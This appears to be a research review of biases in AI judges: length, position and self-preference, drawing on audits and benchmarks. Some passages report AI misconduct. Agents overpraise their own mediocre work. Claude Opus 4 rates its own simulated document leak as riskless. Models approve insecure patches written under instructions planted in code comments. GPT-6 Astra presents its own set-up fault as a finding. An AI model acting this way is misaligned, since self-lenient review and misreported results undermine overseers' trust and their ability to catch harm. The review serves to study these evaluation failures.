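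The score for the expansion pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter one in 30% would score +0.40.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) published a much larger audit, *Reliability without Validity*, in June. They tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 pairs of natural answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. At a correlation of 0.01, length accounts for about a hundredth of one percent of the variation in verdicts.

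All five of Soumik's judges also took part in the June audit, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| Judge | Expansion score, short prompt | Expansion score, step-by-step reasoning | Expansion score, reasoning plus rubric | Chose the complete answer, short prompt | Correlation found by Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 0.0011 |
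| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 0.0035 |

With the short prompt, the two Gemini models and Llama preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude preferred shorter ones. Claude's preference could easily be chance, since it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer 22 and 20 more times than the shorter one, which is unlikely to be chance.

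The judging prompt mattered as much as the model. Both GPT-4o and Claude moved towards longer answers when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, and moved a little further when the prompt also included a rubric with criteria such as completeness and depth of reasoning. A judge that has to list each answer's strengths may find more to list in the longer one. The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, so a developer who chose the prompt with the highest agreement would have chosen the one that most favoured longer answers.

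Gemini's "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 expansion pairs. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 the longer answer was the one without padding. The score therefore measures a preference for longer text in general, not only for padding.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits used largely the same judges, so they disagree because they measured different things. Soumik kept the content roughly constant and changed the length. Norman and colleagues took pairs of real answers, in which the longer one may be better, worse, or from a wordier model. In such pairs, larger differences in quality can mask a preference for padding. A correlation also treats the effect of length as linear, whereas a judge may respond to a doubling of length and ignore a difference of 20 words.

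These reasons might explain a small correlation, but the June figures are too small to take at face value. A judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction on 2,391 pairs, just by chance. Yet all but three of the 21 judges had correlations below 0.005. Most of them also agreed with the human label more than 80% of the time when the label wasn't a tie. If human preferences on MT-Bench rise with length, as the analysis in *InspectorRAGet* found, a judge that usually agrees with people should show some of the same correlation.

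One possible explanation, though only a guess, is how the calculation handled the order of presentation. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. If the calculation reversed the verdict for the second order but not the length difference, or vice versa, a real preference for longer answers would cancel out almost exactly.

Norman and colleagues caution against generalising from their results. They used a single judging prompt and suppressed the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4, and Soumik's results show how much both choices could matter. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the judges released in 2026 appear only in Norman and colleagues' audit, which uses the less informative measure.

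### Length or the appearance of coverage

A judge that rewards length itself would score the bus report higher if its summary were pasted in three times. A judge that rewards apparent coverage would reject that version, but it might give a higher score to one with six extra pages on the history of electric vehicles, battery chemistry and European transport policy. Those pages contain real information and make the report look thorough, but they don't help the city decide.

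A program can detect repetition, and a developer can cap the number of pages. Apparent coverage is harder to catch because the judge has to work out what the question required and check how much of the report addresses it.

Most of the evidence from short answers fits the second fault better. GPT-4 rejected answers that Hu and colleagues pasted three times, and it rejected all but two of the padded lists that Zheng and colleagues made. It was less discerning when the extra text looked like work. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) with questions that needed no calculation because the prompt already contained the answer. GPT-4 judges systematically preferred long answers with needless calculations, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

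A judge's preference for formatting could also easily be mistaken for a preference for length, because long research reports usually have headings, bullet points and tables. Soumik compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in favour of the formatted version was +0.76 and Claude's was +0.68, both larger than any judge's preference for length. On 30 of these pairs, two people (one of them Soumik) chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing.

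LongJudgeBench contains two examples on the scale of the bus report. In the first, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The hard part was choosing the direction of the field. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered the simulation software's syntax and other general topics, and only a few sentences dealt with the direction. Qwen3-Max, the best judge overall in the benchmark, gave the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

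In the second case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a communication method that Anthropic had recently released. The report was about 14,000 tokens long and mainly covered a different Anthropic feature that also streams data. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

Chen and colleagues attribute only the first error to superficial coverage. They attribute the second to confusion between two technical concepts, which could have happened with a one-page answer. They chose both cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often such failures occur. If Qwen3-Max gives nearly every report about 9, its score of 9.26 reflects general leniency more than a reward for background material.

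A rubric can help because it makes the judge look for particular content. Under the bus rubric, six pages of history neither gain nor lose points, since no criterion mentions them or penalises irrelevant material. A criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" would bring the problem back, because background pages give an impression of depth.

### Padding at 10,000 tokens

The controlled evidence comes from texts much shorter than a research report. The longer answers in Soumik's expansion pairs averaged 178 words, and the longest references that Hu and colleagues wrote had 1,000 words. The bus report has about 7,500 words. Chen and colleagues didn't pad or shorten any of the documents in LongJudgeBench. The studies discussed here offer only two selected cases on padding at report length, and neither includes a shorter version for comparison.

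The preference for length could shrink in longer documents. A judge may already regard a 20-page report as thorough, so five more pages would make little difference. The tanh term in the regression of Dubois and colleagues levels off in this way, though they fitted it to short answers. The preference could also grow, because checking whether each page is relevant to the question takes more work in a long report, and a judge that can't do this may rely on the table of contents instead. The planted-error experiments make the second possibility plausible, since judges missed many faults that they could have found only by comparing distant passages.

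Applying the length correction to long reports would be risky for now. Some questions need 25 pages, and if the regression attributes the success of those answers to length, the correction would push an agent to leave things out. It is safer to use the regression to measure how strongly verdicts depend on length, and then decide whether that dependence is a fault.

A direct test would need perhaps 100 reports and three copies of each, with 3,000 tokens added to each copy. The first copy would gain repetition, the second accurate but irrelevant background, and the third material that addresses a neglected part of the question. Experts would confirm that only the third copy is better. A judge that scored all three copies above the original would be rewarding length, while one that marked down the repetition but rewarded the background would be rewarding apparent coverage.

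Existing data would allow an easier first check. LongJudgeBench includes expert scores for 840 research reports. A researcher could subtract the expert's score from the judge's for each report and see whether the difference grows with length. If it does, that would suggest that judges overrate long reports, although it could also mean that experts lose patience with them.

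## Does the order in which outputs are shown change the verdict?

Yes, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. On short answers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro change their verdicts on only 2% to 4% of pairs when the order of the two answers is swapped. On texts of a few thousand tokens, other judges changed their verdicts on 11% to 79% of pairs. Length is a plausible cause of the difference, but no published experiment has shown that it is.

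Position bias means that a verdict depends on the order in which outputs appear. It can arise in both pairwise and listwise judging.

### The swap test

To detect position bias, a researcher shows the judge two reports, then shows them again in the opposite order. A judge that responds only to quality picks the same report both times, while one that favours whichever comes first picks a different report each time.

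Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of reports, seeing each pair in both orders. In six pairs it picks the same report both times. In three it picks whichever report comes first, and in one it picks whichever comes second. Its verdicts conflict on four of the ten pairs, so its inconsistency rate is 40%. Of its 20 verdicts, 12 favor the report shown first, a lean of 10 percentage points above an even split. If two of the four conflicting pairs had favored the first position and two the second, the lean would have been zero, but the inconsistency rate would still have been 40%.

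A judge that guessed at random would have an inconsistency rate of 50%, because it would pick the same position in both orders half the time. A judge that always chose the first position would have a rate of 100%. A rate well above 50% therefore can't come from guessing alone. Ties can lower the rate without any improvement in skill. If a judge calls a tie on 30% of readings at random and guesses on the rest, it picks the same position twice in only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 24.5% of pairs.

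### Short answers and close calls

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first position. Shi, Ma and colleagues studied the problem in more detail in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks.

When given identical prompts repeatedly on MT-Bench, GPT-4o reached the same verdict almost every time. When the two answers were swapped, its verdict stayed the same on only 76% of pairs, so order rather than chance must explain nearly all of the other 24%. Claude 3 Haiku's verdict stayed the same on 57% of MT-Bench pairs and 23% of DevBench pairs. The DevBench figure is lower than random guessing would produce, with or without a tie option, because the model mostly chose whichever answer came second.

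Shi and colleagues then used regression to find what predicts consistency. On MT-Bench, leaving out the quality gap between the two answers raised the unexplained variation by 25%, while leaving out their length raised it by 0.1%. When two answers are nearly equal, the judge has little else to base its verdict on, so the order can determine it.

The result for quality is partly an artifact of the method. Shi and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they used each model's win rate according to the same judge, counting every contradictory pair as a tie. If a judge contradicts itself on 40% of pairs, no model's win rate can exceed 80% or fall below 20%. Contradictions therefore limit how large a quality gap can be measured. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the regression suggests. For length, MT-Bench answers are short, so the weak effect found there is little evidence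 about reports fifty times as long.

The judges also compared three answers at a time, with each answer appearing once in each position. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% to 68%, and GPT-3.5's from 70% to 34%. Some drop is expected with three answers, because a judge guessing at random would pick the same winner in all three orders only one time in nine.

The same judge can favour the first position on one task and the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Among the 329 pairs where order swayed it, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 273 and whichever came first both times in 27. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and use that measurement to correct its verdicts on another.

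### Swapping longer texts

Chen and colleagues ran the swap test on 263 pairs of creative texts and 90 pairs of clinical reviews, the two parts of LongJudgeBench that already consisted of pairs. The judges had no rubric or reference. The table shows how often each judge chose the same position in both orders.

| Judge | Creative writing, inconsistent | Clinical reviews, inconsistent | Creative writing, agreement with people on the consistent pairs |
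|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 55% |

The last column is calculated from Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures, which average the two orders. If a judge picks a different output when the order is swapped, it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on that pair is 50%. Excluding such pairs gives the judge's agreement with people on the remaining pairs, provided it never called a tie.

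GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% is far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A judge that ignored the texts and chose one particular position 88% of the time would score about the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also clearly above 50% on creative writing. GPT-5.2's 55.6% on the reviews is 50 of 90 pairs, which random guessing could easily produce.

The swap test checks whether a judge's verdict stays the same when the order changes, but a consistent verdict can still be wrong. Kimi-K2.6 was least inconsistent on creative writing, yet its stable verdicts matched people's preferences only 57% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept its verdict on just 100 of the 263 pairs, but was right on 72 of them.

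*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) had judges compare whole coding sessions, including the agent's messages, tool calls and file edits. It separated the difference that remained when the order was swapped from the part that changed with order. Order effects looked secondary overall, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove the judges unbiased. If judges favoured the first position in some comparisons and the second in others, those biases would largely cancel in the overall result.

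### Why the short and long figures don't line up

Norman and colleagues found much smaller position effects in their June 2026 audit of short answers. On MT-Bench, the effect ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and it was below 10 for 19 of the 21 judges. It was 4.7 points for GPT-4o-mini, the only model also in LongJudgeBench.

The figures 4.7 and 78.7 are not comparable, because the first is a lean and the second an inconsistency rate. As the ten bus reports showed, a judge can have no lean and still often give inconsistent verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from short answers in seven languages. Qwen3-32B had almost no average lean, yet kept its verdict after the swap only 68% of the time.

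Norman and colleagues also report how often verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped, which is a closer match. The average over 17 judges was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's figures from both studies.

| Work compared | Mean length (tokens) | GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench answers | 194 | 12.7% |
| JudgeBench answers | 446 | 38.0% |
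| Creative writing | 3,509 | 78.7% |
| Clinical reviews | 4,764 | 48.9% |

Judges are less consistent on the long texts, but length explains the pattern poorly. Inconsistency is three times as high on one set of short answers as on another, and it is lower on the reviews than on the creative texts, which are shorter. How close the two outputs are in quality explains the pattern at least as well. MT-Bench includes answers from models as far apart as GPT-4 and Llama-13B, so many of its pairs are easy to judge. The creative texts are filtered for objective defects and paired by length, and the texts in each pair differ mainly in style and emotional effect.

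The procedures also differ. MT-Bench allows ties, and a judge that calls a close pair a tie in both orders counts as consistent. Norman and colleagues suppressed built-in reasoning, and doing so made Qwen3-32B less consistent in Chen and colleagues' test. Neither study swapped the order of outputs as long as the bus report. LongJudgeBench's research reports are scored individually, so there were no pairs to reverse.

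To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to keep the quality gap between the two documents constant. One way is to take two short reports, one with a planted error, and add the same accurate material to both until they reach 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The judge would see every pair in both orders, and twice in the same order to measure noise. If reversing the order changed more verdicts as the reports got longer, and that increase was larger than the increase in noise, length would be the cause.

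LongJudgeBench allows a version of this test that takes less work. Its RealDeepResearch set has 16 reports on each of 40 tasks, which makes 4,800 possible pairs with expert scores. A researcher could choose pairs whose expert scores differ by the same amount, group them by length and run the swap test on each group.

### Judging both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Each output appears once in the favoured position, so a constant bias cancels out.

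If the judge picks the first report in both orders, averaging the two verdicts gives a tie, even when one report is clearly better. Repeating the procedure won't help if the judge is as stable as GPT-4o was on identical prompts.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how much is lost. Let *q* be the pull of the quality difference on the judge, *b* its pull towards the first place, and σ the logistic function. Averaged over both orders, the judge prefers the better report with probability

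½ [σ(*q* + *b*) + σ(*q* − *b*)]

When the reports are equally good, *q* is zero and the average is exactly one half, so averaging removes the order bias. But when the reports are close in quality, the judge's sensitivity to the difference is multiplied by about 1 − *D*², where *D* is the probability that it picks the first of two equal reports minus the probability that it picks the second.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good reports 90% of the time, so that *D* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. Suppose also that without this bias it would prefer the better bus report 60% of the time. With the bias, it prefers that report 93% of the time when it comes first and 14% when it comes second, an average of 54%. The judge still slightly favors the better report, but a developer would need nearly three times as many comparisons to be as sure of this as with an unbiased judge.

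Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders can greatly reduce its sensitivity. After averaging, Llama-4-Scout retained 54% of the sensitivity that Liu and colleagues estimated for it when they accounted for position. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, so averaging produces a tie for nearly every pair.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating each judge's bias toward one position as part of the statistical model that ranks the systems. On MT-Bench, this moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 and made the ranking match human votes. The correction helps when many comparisons feed one ranking. It helps much less when a training algorithm needs a verdict on one particular pair, because knowing a judge's bias isn't enough to determine which output it would have chosen without that bias.

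Averaging over both orders also doubles the number of tokens the judge reads, from 20,000 to 40,000 for a pair of 10,000-token reports. If a model in training writes 16 reports on the same question, comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 verdicts and about 4.8 million input tokens. Scoring each report once takes 160,000, a thirtieth as much.

### Scoring one work at a time

Pointwise judging avoids the effect of output order because each prompt contains only one report. The order of the criteria may still have a smaller effect. Mikhailov and colleagues cite evidence that it affects the scores when a judge marks several criteria in one reading.

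Scoring outputs separately makes it harder to tell them apart, because the scores often tie. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, those ties made chatbots much less accurate. Ties are more likely with long reports if a judge gives nearly everything that looks thorough an 8 or a 9. A pairwise judge must pick the better of two such reports, but the swap test shows that its choice may be unreliable when they are close in quality.

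Scores can also drift, because nothing in the prompt fixes what a 7 means. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable than scores. Norman and colleagues add that companies update the models behind their online services, sometimes without notice, so a 7 from March may not equal a 7 from June. Drift does little harm when one judge scores a batch of 16 reports in the same afternoon, but it matters when a developer compares this month's agent with last month's. In that case, rescoring the old reports alongside the new ones is safer.

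## Do judges favour their own work?

Some judges favour their own work, but by much less than the first studies suggested. When a model votes for its own wrong answer, the usual reason is that it can't tell the answer is wrong, and it would have voted for another model's wrong answer nearly as often. Some larger models still show a real preference for their own text. Models also tend to judge work leniently if they wrote it earlier in the same conversation. The controlled evidence comes from short answers and single code patches, and the evidence from work lasting hours is mostly anecdotal.

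Researchers can swap the order of two reports, but they can't swap who wrote them. That makes favouritism harder to isolate than position bias.

### Why a judge might pick its own report

Suppose Claude and GPT each write a report on the city's buses, and Claude, acting as judge, picks its own. This choice alone doesn't show bias, because Claude's report may be better. A strong model that always writes a better report than a weak rival is judging correctly if it always picks its own.

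Claude may also favour text that resembles its own writing, whoever the author is. Or it may recognise the report as its own, or infer this from the conversation, and judge it more leniently.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If Claude's report is better, nothing needs fixing. If Claude likes familiar prose, hiding the author's name won't help, but a judge from another developer might. If Claude is lenient because it knows that it wrote the report, showing it the report in a new conversation should be enough.

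Self-preference means favouring one's own outputs beyond what their quality warrants, for whatever reason. Self-attribution bias is the narrower tendency to judge the same output more kindly when it appears as one's own.

### The first studies

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries of news articles, and that models that recognised their own text also tended to prefer it. This was worrying because it suggested that judges were using information about the author that they had not been given.

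Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed a simpler cause, which *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes as familiarity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, word by word. Models gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, and a model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model. If this is the cause, a judge can favour its own work without recognising it, and would equally favour a person's text written in the same style.

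Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the early tests didn't compare the judge's votes with the true quality of the answers, so a judge that correctly preferred its own answers counted as biased. Later studies fixed this by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and counting only the votes a judge cast for its own wrong answers.

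But something other than bias could explain those votes. A model that gets a problem wrong probably lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake when it sees the answer again. It may then choose almost at random, which would favour its own answer about half the time.

### A control group of other models' mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how often a judge votes for wrong answers that it didn't write.

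1. The judge and a second model answer the same question. The researchers keep the cases where the judge's answer is wrong and the second model's is right. For open-ended questions, outside models decide which answer is better.
2. The judge compares the two answers, and the researchers record the probability it gives to its own wrong one. Say this is 40%.
3. The researchers look for other models that also answered this question wrongly.
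4. The judge compares each of those wrong answers with the same right answer. Say it gives them 38% and 34%, an average of 36%.
5. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first. The judge's self-preference on this question is 4 percentage points, not 40.

They then average the differences over all such questions and run a paired t-test, which checks whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain. The judge never sees its own answer in the fourth step, so favouritism can't explain why it chooses a wrong answer there. It might not know the mathematics, or it might prefer confident prose.

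Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control group accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments the judge showed no self-preference or favoured others' work, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

The replication of the study by Panickssery and colleagues found the opposite result. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% chance of winning, 18 percentage points lower than it gave other models' inferior summaries. This reversal is less certain than the loss of the original effect, because there were only 59 such cases and GPT-5, rather than people, decided which summaries were inferior.

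### What the control left behind

The average of 89.6% does not show the difference between small and large models. The table shows results for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first column of results is the average probability that the judge gave to its own wrong answer.

| Judge | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Number of wrong answers |
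|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

The excess rose with every increase in model size. It also rose with size on open-ended instructions, from −2.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 11.9 points for the 32-billion one. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU but none on a set of competition mathematics problems, so size isn't the only factor.

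The average also makes the judges look less biased, because it counts a model whose excess falls below zero as a reduction of more than 100%, as happened with several small models. For Qwen2.5-72B, the kind of model developers would choose as a judge, the control removed between 60% and 69% of the measured bias on mathematics, general knowledge and code. Roughly a third of the original effect remained, although the sample is small and the model dates from 2024.

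The control is imperfect because two wrong answers can differ in how bad they are, and a judge might reasonably prefer the less bad one. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by restricting the control group to models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and separately to models of similar overall ability. Both checks gave much the same results, with larger margins of error.

The control doesn't separate recognition from familiarity. If Qwen2.5-72B favours its own answers because they sound natural to it, that preference will also appear in the excess.

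A judge that barely favours its own work isn't necessarily safe to use. Qwen2.5-3B showed hardly any favouritism, yet it voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time. Such a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones on the questions it finds hard, and replacing it with an equally weak model would change very little.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, published in April 2026, looks at pairs of answers that are about equally good, rather than at a judge's mistakes.

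Twenty models each answered 100 short requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored all 2,000 answers on a ten-point scale. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

Each model then judged its own answer against equal ones, in both orders. Its self-preference was the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times, minus the share in which it picked a given answer both times when it had written neither. The subtraction allows for judges whose choice changes with the order. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and a given answer by another model in 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points.

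Eight models favoured their own work, nine favoured other models' work, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, at −22.9 points. A correction that assumed every judge favours itself would therefore make about half of these judges worse.

Capable judges were still often biased. Of the thirteen models that could reliably pick the better of two answers when the gap in quality was large, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers and three were neutral.

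These figures depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as equal. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin that defined a tie, so many of the "equal" pairs may not have been equal. Claude may appear to underrate its own answers because GPT-5 and Gemini overrate them. In a check on 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of pairs.

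The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in four models that favoured their own answers. The judge compared the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, mostly because of a 69.9% drop in LongCat-Flash-Chat. In the other three models, it fell by less than 20% on average.

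Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse in this study, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in Qwen models.

### The same patch in a different conversation

Both studies test whether a judge prefers its own text to someone else's. Khullar and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only whose work it appeared to be, so any change in the rating must come from the apparent authorship.

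In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and then rated their own patches for correctness. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In the neutral version, the patch was presented in a new conversation as a user's submission. In the other versions, the model rated the patch right after writing it, either in the same reply or in its next one.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the reply after it wrote the patch and 0.89 in the same reply. GPT-5 therefore rated a broken patch above a working one about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation and about 11 times in 100 in the same reply. The ratings of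 broken patches rose more than those of working ones, which makes a reviewer more likely to approve broken code.

In another experiment, researchers planted comments in the code that instructed the model to write something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked models whether to approve them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was presented as their own earlier work.

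In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the action in a new conversation, but rated the same leak 0 when the action was its own. Equally large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

The effect was largest when a model rated something it had actually just produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in a conversation that made them look like its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Telling a model that it or another model had written a patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Similarly, in the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a note naming the judge's own model family as the author barely changed accuracy.

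So the authorship label matters much less than the conversation in which the work appears. Most benchmarks test a judge on patches that someone else wrote, so a developer who does the same could conclude that the judge is reliable and then find it lenient when it reviews its own. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce this leniency either.

A simple remedy is to have the model review its own patch in a new conversation. But GPT-5's score of 0.99 in that setting partly reflects an easy evaluation, in which patches either passed or failed a fixed set of tests. The models that reviewed real pull requests in a fresh context still missed many bugs.

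### Builds that last for hours

In March 2026, Anthropic described agents that built whole applications over several hours. One of the two main obstacles was that agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, which has no pass-or-fail test.

To address this, the developer gave the judging to a separate agent, also running on Claude. For web design, this evaluator opened the page in a browser, took screenshots, and scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The first agent then revised the page, up to 15 times in runs of up to four hours.

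When building whole applications, the two agents agreed before each stage on what would count as finished. One stage of building a program for making video games had 27 criteria. The evaluator clicked through the running application like a user and failed the stage if any of its main scores fell below a threshold.

Separating the two roles didn't remove the leniency. In early runs the evaluator found real problems, then concluded that they weren't serious after all and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The developer read the evaluator's logs, found verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading was reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

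Anthropic concluded that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. This is plausible and fits the results of Khullar and colleagues, but Anthropic reports no measurement of it. In its comparison, a single agent built a game maker whose characters didn't respond to the controls, while the full system, which included a separate evaluator, built one that worked. The full system also cost more than 20 times as much and had a planning agent that expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features. The evaluator may account for much of the improvement, but one run of each system isn't enough to tell how much.

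The account also doesn't show that the leniency was favouritism. A reviewer that excuses a bug it has found may do so for any author. An evaluator that never opens a nested menu misses the errors inside it, just as the judges of long agent logs missed errors when they stopped reading early.

With a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the developer cut evaluation to a single pass at the end because the model could do more of the work reliably alone. The evaluator was still worthwhile for the parts of a build at the limit of the model's ability, which are also where a judge of equal ability is most likely to be unsure.

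### Work measured against a human standard

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a single attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

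Agents can misjudge their own research. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up. A reviewer who asked why so many runs were empty would have caught the mistake.

The result was the same with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for employees.

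A model may produce a cluttered chart because it thinks cluttered charts are good. This is perhaps what happened in October, when Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart and an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. If such a model picked its own chart over the designer's, it might be favouring its own work, or it might prefer any cluttered chart to the designer's. The control group of Roytburg and colleagues could be used to distinguish these explanations, by showing the judge another model's chart beside the designer's. If the judge picks that chart just as often as its own, the fault is in its taste, and removing its own chart from the comparison won't correct it.

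### Does the bias grow with length?

None of these experiments shows whether the length of the work affects how much judges favour their own. Roytburg and colleagues and the April study used short questions, and neither varied the length of the answers while holding authorship fixed. Khullar and colleagues note that they didn't study realistic work over many turns, or what happens when software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's input limit. The builds at Anthropic were long, but there was no short version for comparison.

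Judges' apparent preference for their own work could rise or fall as texts get longer. Judges miss more errors when finding them means comparing distant passages, so a judge of long reports will more often be unsure which is better. It would then vote for its own flawed work more often, even without favouritism. A long text also gives a model more material from which to recognise its own style.

However, an agent that has worked for days may no longer have its early work in its context window. When it rereads a file from last week, it's in much the same position as a reviewer in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues saw a slight effect of this kind: longer reasoning sometimes weakened the bias, perhaps by putting distance between the writing and the rating.

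The matched control would work at any length, but it takes more effort as reports get longer. Several models have to write flawed reports on the same question, and experts have to confirm that the flaws are equally serious, which is the harder requirement for a 25-page report.

### Is a second copy of the model enough?

Using a separate copy of the same model as judge should remove most of the leniency that comes from sharing a conversation, which was the largest effect that Khullar and colleagues found. It can't remove a preference for familiar prose, because the same prose is familiar to the copy. A different model from the same developer may not remove it either, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that models also prefer the outputs of closely related models. The April study didn't separate this effect from self-preference.

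Copies of a model also share mistakes. According to a comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a judge in effect grades an answer by answering the question itself and comparing the results. Two copies of one model will tend to reach the same answer, right or wrong, so each will tend to mark the other correct. Similarly, a person who marked their own exam a week later would tend to miss their own mistakes.

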